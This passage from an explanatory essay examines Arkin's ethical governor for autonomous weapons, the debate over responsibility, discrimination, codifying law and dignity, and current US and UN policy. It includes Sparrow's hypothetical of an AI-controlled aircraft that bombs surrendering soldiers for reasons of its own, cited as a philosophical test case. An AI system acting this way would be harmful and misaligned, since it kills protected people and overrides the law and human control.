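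Engineers can also restrict a trained robot without understanding how it chooses actions, by removing the forbidden ones before it chooses. Suppose a robot has learned to fire with probability 0.7, wait with probability 0.2 and withdraw with probability 0.1. If firing would be unlawful, the engineers' code sets the probability of firing to zero and scales up the others, so the robot waits with probability 2/3 and withdraws with probability 1/3. This method, called action masking, comes close to what Arkin wanted from ethical behavioral control, because the robot never selects the unlawful shot. The robot can also still choose a lawful action, whereas a simple governor would only have canceled the shot.

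The mask still needs a correct list of forbidden actions at every moment, and producing that list requires the same constraints and perception as the governor's check. If the mask evaluates one action at a time, it will also allow all five strikes on the fuel depot.

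## Objections and replies, 2007 to 2026

The first major objection appeared in 2007, the same year as Arkin's design, and concerned who would be to blame when an autonomous robot killed unlawfully.

### Who answers for an unlawful killing

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers. The soldiers have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for anyone else. It has reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, asked who should stand trial, and he rejected all three candidates:

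- **The programmers** deserve blame only if they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer about the risk, and a machine that learns from experience can make choices they could neither predict nor control.
- **The commanding officer** accepted a risk by sending the weapon out. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer takes the blame for a decision that someone else, or something else, made.
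- **The machine** is no use as a defendant, because punishment has to make the offender suffer.

Sparrow argued that using autonomous weapons would be unethical because a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death. He compared them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but understand too little to be blamed. He also doubted that having a human approve each shot would solve the problem for long. Combat is getting faster, and a pilot who fires because a computer has labeled an aircraft "foe" already relies on the computer to identify the target.

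Arkin's architecture offers a reply, because engineers write the law into a constraint set that people can read, and the responsibility advisor records who accepted which obligations. After an unlawful shot, investigators could look for a faulty behavior, a missing constraint, a threshold that was too low or an override, and then for the person responsible for it. Arkin also meant something more modest by autonomy than Sparrow did. In *A Roboticist's Perspective on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), he wrote that a roboticist uses the word to mean delegating decisions to a machine that a human has programmed in advance.

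Arkin's robot has no reasons of its own to set against the prohibition on attacking people who have surrendered, and this answers Sparrow's example of the surrendering column fairly well. Sparrow himself allowed that if a weapon's autonomy amounts only to unpredictability, its commander might be responsible for it, as for an artillery shell that lands in the wrong place. Michael Robillard went further in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), calling it incoherent to suppose that a machine makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that in practice some human is obviously responsible for deploying the weapon in almost every case.

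Responsibility for ordinary errors is harder to assign. Suppose the robot classifies a man as a combatant with 97% confidence and kills him, but he was a civilian. The designers disclosed the error rate, the commander chose an approved threshold, and the operator typed a name to accept responsibility. None of them was negligent, and typing a name gave the operator no control over the classifier.

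Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, proposed that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the robots do. If the person accepts it truly voluntarily, this answers much of Sparrow's worry about unfairness. Voluntary acceptance is more plausible for a general or a defense minister than for a junior operator under orders.

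Sparrow objects to autonomous weapons in general, but his objection is strongest against those that learn their own goals. Ethical behavioral control weakens the objection, because the more fully engineers specify the robot's behavior in advance, the less it resembles the robot in his example.

### Telling combatants from civilians

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, raised a more basic objection in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009), arguing that robots could ensure neither discrimination nor proportionality. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he wrote that sensors might reveal that something is human but could reveal little else. He pointed out that British teenagers were already defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hoods.

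Better cameras would only partly help a robot identify combatants. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that distinguishing a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant requires understanding what the person intends. Two men may run toward a checkpoint in the same way, one to attack it and the other to escape gunfire behind him.

Arkin conceded a good deal here, since he treated accurate discrimination as a major assumption of his work.

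When combatants are rare, many of the people a good classifier flags as combatants can be civilians. Suppose 100 of a town's 10,000 people are combatants, and the classifier flags 99% of combatants and 1% of civilians. It flags 99 combatants and 99 of the 9,900 civilians, so half of the people it flags are civilians.

Whether the robot then fires depends on how the engineers calculate λ. If they mistakenly use the classifier's 99% accuracy as λ, the robot passes a threshold of 0.95 and shoots as many civilians as combatants. If they account for how rare combatants are, λ is 0.50 and the robot does not fire. For λ to reach 0.95 in this town from a single look, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 1,900.

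Arkin's robot can take the time to look again. A second reading with the same error rates would raise λ from 0.50 to 0.99 if its errors were independent of the first reading's, but often they would not be. If a farmer's shovel looks like a rifle to a camera, it will probably still look like one to the same camera a minute later. The robot needs a different kind of evidence, such as a view from another side or a report from someone who knows the farmer.

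Machine vision has improved enormously since Sharkey wrote, and widely available AI models can now describe what people in a photograph are wearing, holding and doing. But tests on clear photographs do not measure the error rate that matters for an armed robot, which is how often it flags civilians as targets in the place where it will fight, while the enemy tries to look like them. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) quotes a warning from the military researcher Paddy Walker that data even slightly different from its training data will confound such a weapon.

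Humans do not set a very high standard either. Renic and Schwarz cite a 2018 study in which the analyst Larry Lewis attributed close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan to human misidentification. A robot could improve on that without being perfect. But the figure is a share of casualties, not an error rate per decision, so engineers cannot use it to set a minimum accuracy for a classifier.

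The perception objection applies to the whole architecture, because every component depends on the same information about the robot's surroundings. It also applies to other autonomous weapons, though less to those that attack only military equipment, because a radar transmitter is easier to recognize than an insurgent. Even so, the weapon may not detect that the transmitter is on a school roof.

### Whether the law can become code

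Even a robot with perfect sensors would need rules that capture the law. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), a critique of the ethical governor, the philosopher Andreas Matthias questioned whether Arkin's rules do. He argued that the name "governor" is misleading because the designers and operators of a war robot have conflicting interests, whereas the owner of a steam engine has every reason to want its governor to work. An army wants to obey the law but also to win, and a rule that blocks a shot will sometimes make it lose a battle.

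Ethical behavioral control gives only a little more protection than a bolt-on governor. An operator cannot remove it by disconnecting one component, but a commander who can lower a threshold or load more permissive rules can still weaken it.

Matthias also objected that Arkin confused laws, rules of engagement and moral rules, and that he overlooked conscience and dissent. Arkin's robot can refuse only what its constraint set forbids, while a soldier can also refuse an order that is lawful but cruel.

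In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a more general argument. John Danaher set it out in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015):

1. A robot can exercise moral judgment only if someone can codify moral judgment, that is, reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgment.
3. Therefore, a robot cannot exercise moral judgment.

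They based the second premise partly on the philosopher John McDowell's 1979 argument that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. *A case for "killer robots"* distinguishes this version of the objection from a weaker one, that people could write the rules in principle but the rules would be too complicated to be practical.

Danaher doubted the first premise, arguing that a machine could learn its own principles from a large set of examples, without anyone having to state them. This may be a good defense of robots in general, but it does not help Arkin much, because his condition requires proof and it is hard to prove anything about learned principles.

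In 2018 the philosopher Susanne Burri offered a more useful reply, quoted in *A case for "killer robots"*. She argued that robots need not be "morally sophisticated deliberators" if people confine them to settings where almost all the harm they inflict will be permissible. This suits ethical behavioral control, since engineers can always meet her condition by forbidding more shots.

This approach suits surrender. The law protects a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, which people may do by raising their hands, showing a white cloth, abandoning a vehicle or calling by radio. No list will include every sign, but engineers can forbid the robot to fire on anyone who shows a possible one, and accept that it will sometimes spare an enemy who is pretending. A robot that does not need to protect itself can take that risk, at least when no soldiers or civilians depend on it for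 protection.

Proportionality is much harder, because expected civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Engineers could set the permitted civilian harm to zero, but the robot would then have to let many lawful targets go. Arkin's prototypes relied on people to set a limit for each target in advance. This stores a human judgment without codifying how to make one, and the judgment can go out of date. For example, destroying a bridge may justify some civilian harm while an enemy column is about to cross it, but none after the column has crossed.

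Of the four objections, this one applies most directly to ethical behavioral control. Arkin's condition covers every stimulus, but McDowell's claim implies that any code will eventually get a case wrong. Narrow rules in a simple setting can make such errors rare, which could be enough for a robot to do better than soldiers, as Arkin hoped, but would not satisfy his condition.

### Whether lawful killing is enough

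Danaher imagined a soldier with sound moral judgment who selects the wrong target 20% of the time, and a robot with no moral judgment that does so only 5% of the time. It is hard to prefer the soldier. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accepted that robots might make fewer mistakes of fact and execution, but replied that people who kill in war should also act for the right reasons.

In "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser compared the robot to a racist who joins the army to kill people he hates, but who scrupulously obeys the laws of war. Each killing may be lawful, but there still seems to be something wrong with sending him. A robot doesn't have his bad motives, but it has no good ones either. They allowed that a large enough moral improvement over human soldiers could outweigh this objection.

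Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz focused more on the system around the robot than on its motives. Arkin's case for the robot depends on soldiers committing crimes out of anger, fear or revenge. Renic and Schwarz agreed that such crimes are common, but pointed out that some of the worst killing in history was cold and orderly. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by counting enemy bodies, which rewarded soldiers for killing anyone they could classify as an enemy. Many soldiers treated a conical hat or loose black clothing as grounds for suspicion. In the later US drone program, standards for choosing targets fell as the killing became routine, and an intelligence source recalled that analysts stopped using the targets' names.

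Renic and Schwarz explain how ordinary people take part in such systems using three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman described in 1973. In authorization, people stop questioning violence because an authority has approved it. In routinization, they concentrate on the details of a task and have fewer occasions to ask what it is for. In dehumanization, they stop seeing the victims as people, and may lose some of their own capacity for moral choice. Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to intensify all three, because operators tend to trust a computer's recommendation, may have only seconds to challenge it, and see the target as a match to a statistical pattern.

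This is a good reason to be wary of Arkin's responsibility advisor, since an operator may be clicking through its list of obligations by the fiftieth mission. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) develops the argument by connecting Kelman's processes to "moral deskilling", the loss of moral judgment through lack of practice.

Renic and Schwarz also think these weapons violate human dignity, even when a missile from one does the same damage as a missile from a piloted aircraft. They object to how the weapon selects a person, because it cannot recognize everything that bears on whether he is liable to attack. Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer, had earlier objected that the target cannot appeal to his enemy's humanity.

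Defenders doubt that autonomous weapons differ morally from accepted weapons. Jenkins and Purves argued in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the supposed difference is illusory. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observed in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have had difficulty explaining why it matters whether a machine or a human kills a combatant. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued that the weapons simply execute rules that humans have programmed and do not decide anything. Schwarz and Renic responded to him in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), and the same year Schwarz discussed programmed ethics in "Engineering Moral Failure?", a chapter of *Realities of Autonomous Weapons*.

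The dignity argument seems weak against Arkin's robot in particular. Like a soldier facing the robot, a soldier under artillery fire cannot appeal to anyone's humanity. But the robot is supposed to check whether its target is wounded or has put up his hands, and artillery fire involves no such check. Anyone who condemns the robot for ignoring the individual should therefore condemn artillery more.

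The historical argument is stronger. Suppose a government at war decides that every man of fighting age in a district is a combatant, and its lawyers approve. Some soldiers would refuse to shoot or would deliberately miss. A perfectly controlled robot would apply the definition to everyone, without anger or exceptions. All four of Arkin's components take the constraint set as given, so this objection applies to the whole architecture, and making the robot more reliable would make the problem worse.

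### Arkin's later position

Arkin still believed that the technology could save civilians, but he became more explicit about the need for restrictions. In 2013 he opposed an outright ban because, he argued, robots might ultimately cause fewer civilian casualties than human soldiers. His 2017 paper for UNODA described ethical autonomy as at a very early stage of basic research, and put its possible use in battle "a decade or two away". He also acknowledged several difficulties behind the codification objection: ethical rules are abstract, depend on interpretation and often conflict. He thought war at least had the advantage of an agreed body of law.

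In 2019 Arkin joined a group that included Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, two AI researchers who had campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons. The group proposed a temporary moratorium on developing, deploying, transferring and using such weapons against people, with possible exceptions for some classes of weapon. It also called for research into how to reduce harm to civilians. The proposal was a compromise for Arkin, since a moratorium leaves open the possibility that that research will succeed.

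Arkin's more recent work is about testing. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he, Wagner and colleagues describe a scoring method they are developing with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. A weapon receives a number for legal compliance, where 0 means that the proposed use is illegal and 1 means that it meets the minimum a military lawyer would accept. Letters after the number can show abilities beyond what the law requires, such as deliberately reducing civilian harm further. One example is a child soldier whom it may be legal to shoot, but whom a decent soldier would try not to shoot. Marking these abilities separately from legal compliance partly answers Matthias's complaint that Arkin confused law with morality.

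The evaluators would produce the scores by running the weapon through many simulated variants of a mission, such as the convoy attack from the governor's tests. Each score would combine the weapon's conduct with an assessment of its design and the mission's difficulty. Like any trials, these could expose many faulty behaviors without showing that the weapon meets Arkin's original condition.

### US policy and the United Nations talks

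The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, called for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also required legal reviews, realistic testing, and designs that keep an engagement within the time and area its operators intended. A weapon that could not stay within those limits had to break off or get further instructions.

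The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons and that states must determine whether a new weapon would be lawful. In 2023 they instructed a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus and report to the treaty's review conference in 2026. Also in 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. He wanted it to ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and to regulate other autonomous weapons.

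The directive and the guiding principles leave engineers to choose how a weapon will comply. Neither requires proof that each behavior can produce only lawful force.
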